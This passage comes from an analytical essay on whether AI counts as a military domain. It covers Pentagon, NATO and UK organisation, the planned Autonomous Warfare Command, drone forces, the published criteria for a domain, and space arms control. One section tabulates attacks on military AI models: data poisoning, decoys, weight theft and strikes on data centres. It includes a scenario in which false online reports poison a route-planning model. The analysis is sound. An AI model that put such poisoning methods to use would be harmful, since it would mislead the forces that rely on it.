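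But these articles are arguments by individual officers and scholars, and the structure of China's armed forces doesn't reflect them. None of the three arms that replaced the Strategic Support Force in 2024 is devoted to AI. The Information Support Force, which runs the networks that military AI needs, is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the Pentagon's data offices, though it is far larger and more military.

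### NATO and Britain

NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. The published summary calls AI a "foundational technology" that will probably affect everything NATO does. The ministers agreed on six principles for using it, including lawfulness, reliability and the ability to switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways. In 2022 they set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help turn the principles into practical standards. The allies revised the strategy in July 2024, largely because of generative AI, but kept the same basic approach.

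The board has no forces and cannot give orders to national armies. Member states keep most of the responsibility, since they buy and operate nearly all of the alliance's equipment. NATO does run some AI itself. In 2025 it bought a version of the Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that directs all NATO operations. By January 2026 Maven was in use there and in all the major American combatant commands, according to Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. The allies needed a formal decision to add cyberspace as a domain in 2016 and space in 2019, but they adopted Maven through an ordinary software purchase.

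Britain's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2022) defines AI as "a family of general-purpose technologies". The defence ministry made a small Defence AI and Autonomy Unit responsible for policy and a Defence AI Centre responsible for technical support. It left the Army, Navy, Air Force and other parts of the department to find their own uses for AI.

Britain's 2025 *Strategic Defence Review* treated cyber and electromagnetic operations as a domain and AI as an enabling technology. It proposed a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to lead in that domain. For AI, it proposed faster adoption throughout the armed forces and a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors with weapons from every service.

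### Money and data centres

The United States, NATO and Britain have all given AI to staff offices and shared programmes. These bodies set standards, buy software and help commanders use it, while commanders keep control of the forces. The Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion in fiscal year 2027 for the Maven Smart System and a companion programme for managing battles, equal to about 30 percent of its request for cyberspace operations. It requested this money without calling AI a domain, which weakens Carr's explanation that the Pentagon called cyberspace a domain because it needs a domain in order to budget for something.

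Hardware is the exception to the pattern. Stanley told Congress that early in the war Iranian drones and missiles struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. He took this as a sign that adversaries would try to control "the means of AI production", a view that treats computing power as a strategic asset. The Pentagon's response, the "AI Arsenal", has three tiers. The largest centres, using at least 100 megawatts each, would train models on secret data and sit on military land beside their own power plants. Regional centres of at least 10 megawatts would serve particular commands. The smallest units, of up to one megawatt, would travel by truck or ship and keep working when cut off from the others.

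Portable and replaceable units are a sensible precaution against an ordinary military threat. Iran attacked the Gulf data centres with the same kinds of weapons it fired at air bases, and stopping those weapons is a job for existing air defence units.

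## Separate commands for autonomous systems

On 30 September 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to rename AI, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new four-star headquarters for drones and other robotic systems. The Pentagon wants it working by October 2027. The Senate had been considering a similar command since June. "It's not a new domain," a committee staffer said of the Senate proposal, because uncrewed machines already operate in the air, on the sea and beneath it (Defense One, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

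A technology can get its own command without anyone calling it a domain. Autonomous systems, however, overlap only partly with AI. Southern Command's drone unit, for example, uses autonomous, semi-autonomous and unmanned systems, according to MeriTalk. These categories would include a drone that a pilot steers by video from take-off to impact, even with no AI on board, but not a program that picks targets for a bomber crew, although the program may affect far more strikes.

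### From Replicator to a $55 billion request

The American effort began with Replicator, which Deputy Defense Secretary Hicks announced in August 2023. It was meant to field large numbers of cheap, disposable autonomous systems in under two years. Technical problems and purchasing delays held up deliveries, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems*. In 2025 the Pentagon turned Replicator into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

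The group started with roughly $226 million, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested nearly $55 billion for the group, more than 200 times as much and about seven times its request for cyberspace operations. It requested about $74 billion for all drone and counter-drone work.

Most of the group's money may never arrive. Only about $1 billion of it is in the regular defence budget. The Pentagon expects to get the other $53 billion or more from a reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Leading Senate appropriators oppose this route because it bypasses them. Majority Leader John Thune was unsure whether Republicans had the votes for it, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*.

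The Senate Appropriations Committee has moved some of the one-time requests, worth nearly $69 billion, into regular funding, according to its *Defense, 2027*. The committee argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve lasting progress. Its priorities include munitions, missile defence and shipbuilding as well as drones, so the $69 billion probably replaces only part of what the drone group would lose.

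The $1 billion, which House appropriators backed in June, is the safer figure for judging how highly Washington values autonomous systems. It would still more than quadruple the group's earlier funding, but it is only about an eighth of the request for cyberspace operations.

### Four plans for a command

Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean, moved first. In April 2026 its commander, General Francis Donovan, ordered it to create an autonomous warfare command (U.S. Southern Command, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The unit is supposed to work with allies in the region against drug cartels, help after major disasters and coordinate with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Its job is to use drones in one region, and the services still have to supply its equipment and people.

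On 29 April, Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would "shortly announce a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare". A sub-unified command is a headquarters beneath a combatant command, as Joint Special Operations Command is beneath Special Operations Command. According to DefenseScoop, the status usually shows that military leaders consider a mission lasting and important. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, later wrote as though the command already existed. DIU's *Autonomous Warfare* describes the office as the command's "commercial engine", which would run competitions to choose the command's equipment.

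Senators then proposed a more senior command. On 11 June the Senate Armed Services Committee released a summary of its defence policy bill, which would permit a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command under a four-star officer. Members had considered creating a new military service or leaving drones to the existing services and commands. They settled on a combatant command after what one official called a "very long, very spirited and very useful debate", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

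The bill does not require the Pentagon to do anything. Senator Tim Kaine supported the amendment on the command but voted against the bill as a whole. He stressed that the amendment was "permissive, not mandatory" and expected the Pentagon and the committee to work out the details together.

Hegseth's September announcement went further than the committee had. The new headquarters would have "service-like authorities", the kind of powers Congress has gradually given Cyber Command. According to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026), it would be the country's twelfth combatant command.

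| | Senate committee's bill | Hegseth's plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command | Autonomous Warfare Command |
| Buying equipment | Limited powers, including buying drones directly from the marketplace | Purchasing combined with operations, and more spending decisions made near the front |
| Testing | Special powers to test and evaluate new weapons | Operators and engineers improve equipment together in quick cycles |
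| People | The services eventually take back the job of raising drone forces | New career fields in every military department |

The last row contains a disagreement about the command's long-term role. Senate staff described the command as a way to "go fast" at first and then hand the training and equipping of drone units back to the services. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth wants "career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters". A headquarters becomes much harder to shrink once thousands of people have built careers around it.

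In the same speech, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, which will study the future of war and identify the domains that American forces must master. Emil Michael is setting it up, and its directors include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, a founder of the drone maker Anduril. So the Pentagon is reconsidering its list of domains separately from its plans for autonomous systems.

### The plan in December 2026

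The committee had approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. On 14 July a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed because it received 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. Republican leaders were still trying to bring the bill to the floor on 27 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In early December the provision on the robotics command was still not law.

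The Pentagon is going ahead anyway, and Hegseth gave the planning to a team called Project Agincourt. Its chief executive is Owen West, the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, and its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. In October Hegseth said that each service would also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

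On 30 November West and Strasiser sent senior officials a one-page memo of deadlines, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They planned to tell the services which robotics career fields to create by 4 December, to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of the month, and to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. The command should reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027.

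According to Vincent, a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress does not pass a law, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" under the memo. Cyber Command started under another command, and a drone headquarters could probably start the same way, with fewer powers of its own.

The command's approved mission, also given in the memo, is largely about equipment. The command is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone cost. Building and sustaining equipment is normally the job of a military service. The mission also includes delivering "persistent combat power", but regional commanders such as the head of Indo-Pacific Command would presumably still direct most of the drones in a war.

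### Ukraine's and Russia's drone forces

Congressional officials said that two foreign examples had influenced the Senate proposal. Ukraine established its Unmanned Systems Forces in 2024, and Russia started a force of the same name in 2025.

The Ukrainian force is a separate branch of the armed forces, closer to an American service than to a combatant command. Its units fight with air, ground and sea drones, and it also works on training, tactics and the adoption of new equipment. In late 2025 its commander, Robert Brovdi, said it had about 2 percent of Ukraine's military personnel and caused roughly a third of Russian losses.

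Those figures are impressive, but they come from an officer with an interest in the force's growth. They also don't show that separate organisation produced the results, because the force contains some of Ukraine's most experienced drone units, several of which were successful before they joined. A fair test would compare similar crews inside and outside the force, using the same equipment on the same part of the front.

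Ukraine also left many drones with ordinary brigades, whose own drone units scout for the infantry and attack nearby vehicles and trenches. The Ukrainian example therefore supports adding a specialist force, but gives little support to taking drones away from regular units.

Russia followed Ukraine in June 2025, when Vladimir Putin said that the country was forming a separate branch. It already had Rubikon, a specialist drone organisation known for hunting Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles. Russia's decision to copy its enemy is some evidence in favour of the idea. But the two countries are fighting the same war, along a front where short-range drones can reach most important targets. American planners worry more about a war in the western Pacific, where distances are far greater and many small drones would need a ship or an aircraft to carry them into range.

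Hegseth's broader lesson from Ukraine was that armed forces need a system built to adapt quickly, whatever type of drone they use. That lesson could also apply in the Pacific. But it supports having short links between operators and engineers, and a four-star headquarters in the United States is only one way to create them.

### The case for putting drones under one command

The main argument for the command is that nobody is in charge of the whole effort. Each service has developed drones for its own needs, with little connection between them. The Pentagon has added more programmes, including the $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program and a joint task force for defence against drones. The Washington Times (2026) reported that critics consider the present programmes too disparate.

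Another lesson Senate staff took from Replicator was that the Pentagon was "buying assets", as one put it, but had no good way to turn them into forces a commander could use. Indo-Pacific Command can't do much with drones unless it also has trained crews, spare parts, radio frequencies and a plan for using the drones alongside ships and aircraft. Purchasing offices don't train crews, and the services had other priorities. The best argument for the new command is that no existing organisation was doing this job well.

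Hegseth's own case for the command is mainly about speed. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). But about three months before the speech, he had put the department's unmanned and autonomous systems into a single purchasing portfolio. If slow purchasing were the only problem, it would have made sense to see whether the portfolio worked before adding a combatant command.

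### The case against another headquarters

The plan would add to the many bodies already working on autonomous warfare. By the autumn of 2026 the Pentagon had the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, Southern Command's unit, the planned sub-unified command, the purchasing portfolio and Project Agincourt. Five days before Hegseth's speech, the Navy had also announced its own centre for working out how to fight with unmanned systems (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). A new headquarters would reduce the confusion only if it absorbed some of these bodies, and Defense One reported in June that it was unclear how the Senate's version would fit with the others. The CSIS researchers who studied the command plan had already warned that the United States tends to add headquarters and rarely merges them.

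Money is a practical obstacle. The start-up funds are supposed to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill as the drone group's $53 billion, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. Without them, the command could open on time with a commander and staff but very little money for drones.

A deeper objection is that a central command could separate drones from the troops who need them. Bryan Clark made this argument about a Cyber Force, and it applies even more strongly to small drones. An infantry platoon uses a small drone much as it uses binoculars, to see what is ahead, and the drone's operator needs to train with the platoon every week.

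Component commands in each service should reduce this problem, since the Army would still raise its own drone crews. But the headquarters would have to borrow its people from the services, an arrangement that has caused problems for Cyber Command. The new command's strength would depend largely on what "service-like authorities" means in practice, especially whether its commander could act without the service chiefs' agreement.

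### Special Operations Command as a model

The United States has organised a headquarters around a function before. Congress created Special Operations Command in 1987, partly because the services had neglected their special operations forces. The services still recruit the Rangers, SEALs and other specialists and give them standard equipment. The command trains them for their missions and has its own budget and the power to buy equipment that only special operations forces need. It has kept these powers for almost forty years, although special operations are not a warfighting domain.

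The Autonomous Warfare Command would adopt most of that design, and the comparison works well for some units. A squadron of long-range attack drones needs rare skills and equipment, and several regional commanders might want to borrow it. One headquarters could reasonably train such units and lend them out.

The comparison with special operations forces is weaker for the drones that ordinary units use every day. Special operations forces are small and have distinct missions, and an infantry battalion can do its job without them. If drones become as common as radios, a command for them would have to either supervise most of the armed forces or limit itself to a few specialised units. The Senate staff's plan to return the work to the services makes most sense in that case. The command would train and equip the first drone units, and the services would take over once drones were routine.

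### The proposal for a Digital Command

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had earlier proposed a Digital Command. This would come closer than a drone command to giving AI its own place in the military structure, but its responsibilities would be harder to separate from those of other commands. Drones can be assigned to particular units, whereas the software that sorts intelligence, plans supply routes and suggests targets is part of every other command's daily work.

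The Pentagon has so far separated AI software from robotic machines. Stanley's office spreads the software through the department, while the planned four-star command would take charge of the machines. Autonomous weapons belong to both categories. One of Stanley's seven projects, Swarm Forge, already develops ways to fight with drone swarms, so Stanley and the new commander will have to agree on who decides what software the drones use.

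## Whether AI passes the tests for a domain

Project Meridian, the study that Hegseth announced in September 2026, is supposed to identify the domains that American forces must master. Officers and scholars have published several tests that the study could use. AI fails the more demanding ones, largely because it is already part of cyberspace. But cyberspace would also have trouble passing some of these tests, and the Pentagon has rejected another proposed domain that does about as well on them as cyberspace. The tests can therefore help assess the case for AI without predicting what the Pentagon will decide.

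### The published criteria

Much of the debate goes back to Patrick Allen and Dennis Gilbert, two retired American officers who specialised in information operations. They set out criteria for a domain in a 2009 book chapter and returned to them in a follow-up article, *Qualifying the Information Sphere as a Domain*, when neither the Pentagon nor NATO had criteria of its own. *There Is No Need For A Cognitive Domain*, by the Swiss officers Patrick Hofstetter and Flurin Jossen, lists Allen and Gilbert's six criteria and adds a seventh, the last in the table. The sea, an undisputed domain, meets all seven.

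| Criterion | How the sea meets it |
| --- | --- |
| Operating there takes unique capabilities | Forces need ships, submarines and trained crews |
| No other domain fully contains it | Most of the ocean is far from any land |
| Both sides' forces can be present | Rival fleets can sail the same waters |
| A side can exert control over it | A navy can hold a strait or close it |
| It can work together with other domains | Ships launch aircraft and put troops ashore |
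| It allows asymmetric action across domains | A cheap missile fired from the shore can sink an expensive ship |
| Treating it separately makes planning simpler | Most moves in a naval battle affect other ships, so a naval staff can plan most of it |

Hofstetter and Jossen's criterion concerns the purpose of domains. Commanders divide a war into parts because the whole is too complicated to plan at once, and the division helps only if most of what happens in each part affects only that part.

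Allen and Gilbert proposed their own domain, an "Information Sphere" that would include cyberspace. That may be why none of their criteria requires a domain to be a physical place. Kreuzer's physical test, in The Strategy Bridge, is much stricter and excludes cyberspace.

In *Defining the 'Domain' in Multi-Domain*, Donnelly and Farley (2019) prefer Jeffrey Reilly's definition of a domain as a "critical macro manoeuvre space" that a force must be able to enter or control to carry out its mission. Without the word "macro", the list of domains could grow forever, since someone could claim that flying at 1,000 feet and flying at 50,000 feet take place in different domains. Because the definition also requires access, outer space became a domain only when Sputnik showed that people could reach it.

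In *The Case for the Sixth Domain of War*, Vailliant and Ajir (2020) credit Allen and Gilbert with a looser, four-part definition. It counts a sphere as a domain if armed forces have an interest in it, can carry out missions in it, may face an opponent there and can exercise control over that opponent. It drops the requirements for unique capabilities and for separateness from other domains. Vailliant and Ajir use it to show that human psychology qualifies as a domain. The definition is too broad to be much use, since it would probably also cover the international banking system, which governments use to put pressure on their enemies.

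### Candidates that did not make the list

The electromagnetic spectrum came closest to becoming a sixth American domain. In late 2015, Breaking Defense reported, Pentagon staff were drafting a policy that would ask the Defense Secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to declare it one. The following year Major General Sandra Finan, a senior official in the chief information officer's organisation, said that the vice chairman, General Paul Selva, was giving the idea "very serious" consideration. According to Breaking Defense's *VCJCS Mulls Newest Domain*, she warned that the Pentagon couldn't just announce a new domain and wanted officials to work out first whether the spectrum needed its own organisation, what that organisation would contain, and how it would attack and defend.

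Officials were also nervous about the word "domain". Bryan Clark, a former Navy aide, thought they were avoiding it because they expected "turf battles" over who would be in charge, as had happened to some extent with cyberspace. He added that the label did not automatically bring funding (Freedberg, 2015, *DoD CIO Says Spectrum May Become Warfighting Domain*).

In its 2020 strategy for the electromagnetic spectrum, the Pentagon ruled out domain status because the spectrum is inseparable from the existing domains (Department of Defense, 2020). Yet in the same document it called the spectrum "a critical battlespace in its own right". It also explained that the spectrum falls into a gap between domains because American forces are organised around them, which is roughly the problem that domain status is supposed to solve.

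The Pentagon gave the electromagnetic spectrum a strategy and a committee rather than domain status. It combined jamming and radio-frequency management into one field and gave a cross-department team 180 days to write a plan. The GAO found that the department had not clearly assigned leadership for the strategy or set up a way to check progress. By its own account, the Pentagon later adopted a plan under which Strategic Command advocates for spectrum operations within the department. That role is much weaker than Cyber Command's.

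The official reason for rejecting the spectrum is not convincing by itself. Kreuzer points out that cyberspace is just as hard to separate from land, sea, air and space. The spectrum also meets Allen and Gilbert's criteria about as well as cyberspace does. Jamming takes special equipment, both sides transmit on the same frequencies, and one side can deny their use to the other. Clark's explanation is more plausible. By 2015 officials had seen the arguments that followed the recognition of cyberspace, and they had good reason not to repeat them.

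Information was briefly on the American list of domains. In July 2017 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs instead made it the seventh "joint function", one of the groups of related activities that commanders have to coordinate in any operation. The other six are command and control, intelligence, fires (the use of weapons), movement and manoeuvre, protection, and sustainment. Information was the first addition in twenty years, according to *Introducing Information as a Joint Function* (Grynkewich, 2018). The Defense Secretary called the change an "elevation" of information, according to *Getting the Joint Functions Right* (Crosbie, 2019).

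A joint function suits something that every force does everywhere, and it doesn't require a new headquarters. It may also fit AI better than any domain would. The new function includes supporting "human and automated decision making". Grynkewich, then a brigadier general on the Joint Staff, gave Project Maven as an example of how the armed forces were adapting.

The human mind is still a candidate domain in Europe, where Poland and Spain recognise a cognitive domain. NATO has adopted a Cognitive Warfare Concept (discussed in Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword*, 2026) but has not recognised the mind as a domain, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by Design*. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that the cognitive domain must stand beside the other five because adversaries already treat it that way, but by that reasoning an adversary could add a domain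 to NATO's list by changing its own doctrine.

Hofstetter and Jossen give the best argument against a cognitive domain. They accept that surprise, fear and deception matter in war, and find that the mind clearly meets two of Allen and Gilbert's six criteria, those on working with other domains and on asymmetric action. Whether it meets the other four depends on how one reads them. But it fails Hofstetter and Jossen's own test of simplicity, because almost every attack on the mind is part of another operation. An air force bombs a city to break morale, or an army stages a false attack to draw the enemy away. Grouping these in a cognitive domain would separate each deception from the operation it supports and give planners more connections to track.

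### AI against each criterion

AI partly meets the requirement for unique capabilities. Building and protecting models takes skills that few soldiers have, such as checking training data and testing how a model behaves when somebody tries to fool it. But most people in uniform will use AI for a job they already do. Clark and Patt, in *Treat AI As Intelligence — Not Technology*, point out that an officer can lead a squad without being an expert in biology. They think an officer can also oversee an AI system without being able to write algorithms, as long as the officer understands its data, its goals and how it will pursue them. On that view, the armed forces need some specialists and many reasonably well-informed users, as they do with computers.

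AI's case for being a domain is weakest on the requirement that no other domain contain it. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Both are stored on machines that are already part of cyberspace under the American definition.

Lax (2024), in *The Strategic Implications of AI in Defense*, accepts that AI exists in cyberspace but argues that its reach goes well beyond it, because AI responds to events and acts on them instead of just storing or moving information. On this account, AI is an "integrator" that ties the existing domains together. This reasonably describes software like Maven. But plenty of older software also acts on the physical world, including the programs that keep fighter jets stable in flight, and few people would place those programs outside cyberspace. Even if Lax is right, tying the domains together doesn't obviously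 make AI a domain itself.

The requirement that both sides be able to share the space is harder to judge. Two fleets share an ocean, but each side in a war runs its own models on its own machines. An enemy who tampers with a model's training data has, in a sense, entered it, and two armies might build on the same publicly available model. So AI can meet this criterion, but mostly as cyberspace does, when one side breaks into the other's systems.

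Control is a bigger problem. Some Chinese writers want "command of intelligence", but command of the air lets a side stop enemy aircraft from flying. Having better models doesn't stop the enemy from using worse ones. A state could try to cut off its enemy's supply of computing power, but that would be closer to a blockade than to winning a battle inside AI. AI therefore fails this test unless "control" is stretched to mean just being ahead.

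AI easily meets the criteria for working with other domains and for asymmetric action. Maven helps aircraft, ships and artillery hit targets, and a little false data could in principle ruin the work of a very expensive system. But fuel meets these criteria too, and nobody proposes making it a domain. Every force depends on fuel, and a cheap drone can destroy a refinery.

AI fails Hofstetter and Jossen's test of simplicity for much the same reason as the mind does. When Maven suggests a target for an aircraft, the suggestion matters because of the air strike that follows, and when a program plans supply routes, the trucks drive on land. A separate AI staff would therefore need to coordinate nearly everything it did with somebody else. Contests purely between AI systems, such as one agent attacking a network while another defends it, would fit better, but they already belong to Cyber Command.

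AI clearly passes two of the seven tests, partly passes two and fails three. It also fails Kreuzer's physical test. It fails half of Reilly's definition because forces don't manoeuvre through it, though access to it may well be vital to a mission.

Cyberspace would probably also fail the test of simplicity, since networks now run through nearly every operation. But when strategists named it a domain in 2004, no recognised domain covered computer networks and the data on them. AI's particular disadvantage is that it came later, when cyberspace already covered both. If cyberspace had never been recognised as a domain, AI would have a much better claim to be a separate one, and the two might now be joint candidates for a single digital domain.

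### Four ways to classify AI

Most specialists prefer to call AI an enabling technology. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted in *Stop Saying “AI”*, writes that AI is "not a discrete technology, like railroads or airplanes" but a general-purpose one, like electricity or the internal combustion engine. The difference matters in practice because a country can count its railway lines and put one ministry in charge of them, whereas electricity is used in everything and each user has to work out what to do with it.

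Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe develop the comparison in *Engines of Power* by looking closely at how electricity affected armed forces. They argue that general-purpose technologies have broad effects on military power that take a long time to appear. Many of the gains come indirectly, through a more productive economy, so the armed forces of countries with a strong industrial base in the technology benefit most.

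The Pentagon's experience fits this theory only in part. GenAI.mil spread through the department far faster than any army could have wired its bases for electric light. But access comes quickly, and Ding and Dafoe would expect delays in the next stage, when staff redesign their routines around AI as Hegseth wants. The number of people with a chatbot is also a very poor measure of how well a unit fights.

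The opposite view is that a central organisation should manage AI. Clark and Patt describe two such proposals. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, wanted the Joint AI Center to manage all of the department's AI work. The vice-chair of a national commission on AI suggested an organisation like Naval Reactors, the office that controls the Navy's nuclear propulsion.

Nuclear propulsion is an odd model for AI because the Navy has a limited number of reactors and can monitor each one closely, while AI programs are spreading through ordinary equipment as software did. Clark and Patt recommend treating AI as another form of intelligence with its own strengths and weaknesses. A commander would match a program to a task much as the services match recruits to jobs. The idea is appealing, but a commander has several months to get to know a new lieutenant and may not have that long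 with a model, because its supplier may replace it overnight.

*Stop Saying “AI”* takes the enabling view further and argues for dropping the general term wherever possible. It sorts military AI into decision support, weapons, support for operations, and administration, then shows that even systems in the same group can be very different. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Clearview AI, which has offered its services to Ukraine, uses face recognition trained on images scraped from the internet, a practice of uncertain legality. Both support decisions, but an objection to scraping photographs of faces hardly applies to a program that tracks ships.

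This is good advice for judging whether a particular system is safe or lawful, but it is less useful for questions about what the systems have in common. The same language model may help choose targets in one office and write memos in another, and both uses may depend on the same supplier and the same few data centres. A hidden flaw in the model, or a dispute between the supplier and the government, would then affect many uses at once. Somebody has to be responsible for those shared parts, and "AI" is still the obvious word for them.

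Treating AI as a type of force avoids that vagueness because it covers machines that a commander can count, crew and deploy. That is why Ukraine could build a branch around them and Hegseth can plan a command. Its advocates have the best case of the four for a new headquarters, because the crews need training and the machines need maintenance. But a drone force leaves out software like Maven, which runs in headquarters.

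The strategic asset framing treats the chips, power stations, data centres and model weights behind AI like oil fields or shipyards. A state wants to protect its own and may want to damage or capture an enemy's. The clearest advocate of this framing in the Pentagon is Stanley, who cited Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf. Some strategists would go further and deter rivals by threatening their AI projects.

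The attacks in the Gulf are good evidence that an enemy will treat data centres as targets, but weaker evidence that destroying them would cripple a military. The buildings were commercial, and American forces kept striking targets at a very high rate in the first weeks of the war. How much a military would lose depends on how quickly it could move its work elsewhere.

Few people argue that AI itself is a domain. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026), the National Defense University paper that proposes "decision-space", comes closest to making a full case. Annett thinks power increasingly comes from shaping the choices available to an opponent. A side with good AI can sort information, rank its options and commit quickly enough to remove the other side's good responses before its opponent's political leaders have time to step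 in.

Annett wants AI called a domain because the label would direct doctrine and planning towards the quality of decisions and the control of escalation, and away from the performance of ships and aircraft. The paper also proposes that a person approve each step when a decision is hard to reverse, and supervise less closely when speed matters more. These are sensible things to work on, but they don't require a domain, since command and control and the use of information to support decisions are already joint functions.

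Decision-space has the same weakness as the cognitive domain. Commanders at sea and in the air already try to decide faster than the enemy and to limit the enemy's options. Moving those decisions into a separate domain would separate them from the ships and aircraft they concern.

### Attacks on AI systems

The best argument for an AI domain is that armed forces can now attack and defend AI systems, and that a thing both sides fight over is a battlefield. This argument doesn't depend on decision-space. An enemy has at least four ways to attack a military model.

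| Attack | How it works | Where it takes place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoning | The enemy plants false data where a model will learn from it or look it up | Cyberspace if the enemy breaks in, otherwise public websites and other open sources |
| Deception | The enemy uses decoys or camouflage that recognition software misreads | Wherever the disguised object is |
| Theft | A hacker or an insider copies the weights | Cyberspace, or the developer's premises |
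| Destruction | Missiles, drones or saboteurs hit a data centre or its power supply | Mostly on land, often from the air |

One reply is that these are all familiar kinds of cyberattack or physical attack, and the attacks in the Gulf support it. Network security covers guarding model weights against hackers, and counterintelligence covers the threat from a dishonest employee.

Advocates of an AI domain could borrow an answer from the earlier argument over cyberspace. The scholar Thomas Rid objected that any violence caused by computer code shows up in some other domain. In *What is the Utility of the Fifth Domain?*, Withers, a Royal Air Force officer, replies that the same is true of aircraft. A bomb dropped from a plane does its damage on the ground, yet the air still counts as a domain. Withers adds that when code permanently destroys data, the effect stays in cyberspace.

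The answer works for aircraft because forces still have to fight in the air. A pilot who wants to stop a bomber has to meet it there or send a missile up to it. An attacker can harm a model without entering a new domain, by breaking into a network, hitting a building or putting something misleading in front of a camera. Vailliant and Ajir suggest sorting operations by where their effects occur, but that doesn't help the case for AI as a domain either. A corrupted program that sends a convoy down the wrong road has its effect on land, and an intruder who scrambles a model's weights damages data in cyberspace.

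Poisoning through open sources is the hardest case for this reply. Lax imagines Iranian-backed militias corrupting terrain data and spreading false reports online. An American planning program then uses this information to choose supply routes, and sends convoys to places where the militias can attack them. Tampering with satellite data would take a conventional cyberattack. But the militias could post the false reports without breaking into anything, so network defenders would have no intrusion to detect. Lax expects large armed forces to be especially vulnerable because they rely on standard procedures and may not notice when the results look strange.

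Lax cites no real case of this scenario, but it does identify a real gap, since a unit that guards networks may not be the right one to notice that a model has learned something false. Still, armies have long planted false reports for their enemies to read, and they didn't need an extra domain to defend against them. The people best placed to catch a poisoned model are the engineers who test it and the intelligence analysts who know the region well enough to doubt the route it suggests. Both need to work closely with the unit that will take that route.

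## Arms control in space, in cyberspace and for AI

Calling something a warfighting domain could discourage restraint by leading rivals to expect fighting there, but it may also help arms control by giving diplomats a defined subject to negotiate about. The record in space and cyberspace suggests that neither effect is very large. States signed the main treaty on weapons in space more than thirty years before American planners listed space as a domain, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons had also failed by then. In cyberspace, governments agreed on voluntary norms four years after the Pentagon published its first strategy for the domain.

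### Space: objects or conduct

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit and from building military bases on the Moon. Conventional weapons in orbit and missiles fired at satellites from the ground remain legal.

The treaty has no provisions for inspecting satellites. The United States could accept that because military and civilian spacecraft were still easy to tell apart. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1966 that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide a programme of bombs in orbit.

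The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first round, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, which they feared could attack their satellites. The Americans replied that the shuttle was civilian, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It added that inspections might reveal too much about American forces.

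In 2008 Russia and China submitted a draft treaty against placing weapons in space to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and they revised it in 2014. The treaty would not stop a country from building ground-launched missiles like the one China tested in 2007. The United States objected to that gap and to the lack of verification. The conference works by consensus and has never begun negotiating on the draft.

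In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, a pledge that restricts conduct but leaves countries free to own the weapons. Compliance is easy to check because anyone with a good radar can see the debris. That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same promise, by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China against. More than 35 countries have done so, but not Russia, China or India, the three other countries that have destroyed satellites in such tests. The United States gave up fairly little, since it had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite.

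The United States already called space a warfighting domain when it made the pledge, so the label didn't prevent it from committing to restraint, at least where debris threatened its own satellites.

Russia's intentions have since become a bigger obstacle. In early 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. The United States and Japan proposed a Security Council resolution repeating the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and urging states not to develop them. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it on 24 April. Russia said it wanted a ban on all weapons in space. Its own draft the following month got seven votes in favour and seven against.

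The UN now has one working group on preventing an arms race in space, which is due to run until 2028. It replaced two rival groups, one concerned mainly with responsible behaviour and the other, which Russia favoured, with a binding treaty. The merger did not settle whether to limit conduct or objects.

### Cyberspace: norms and compliance

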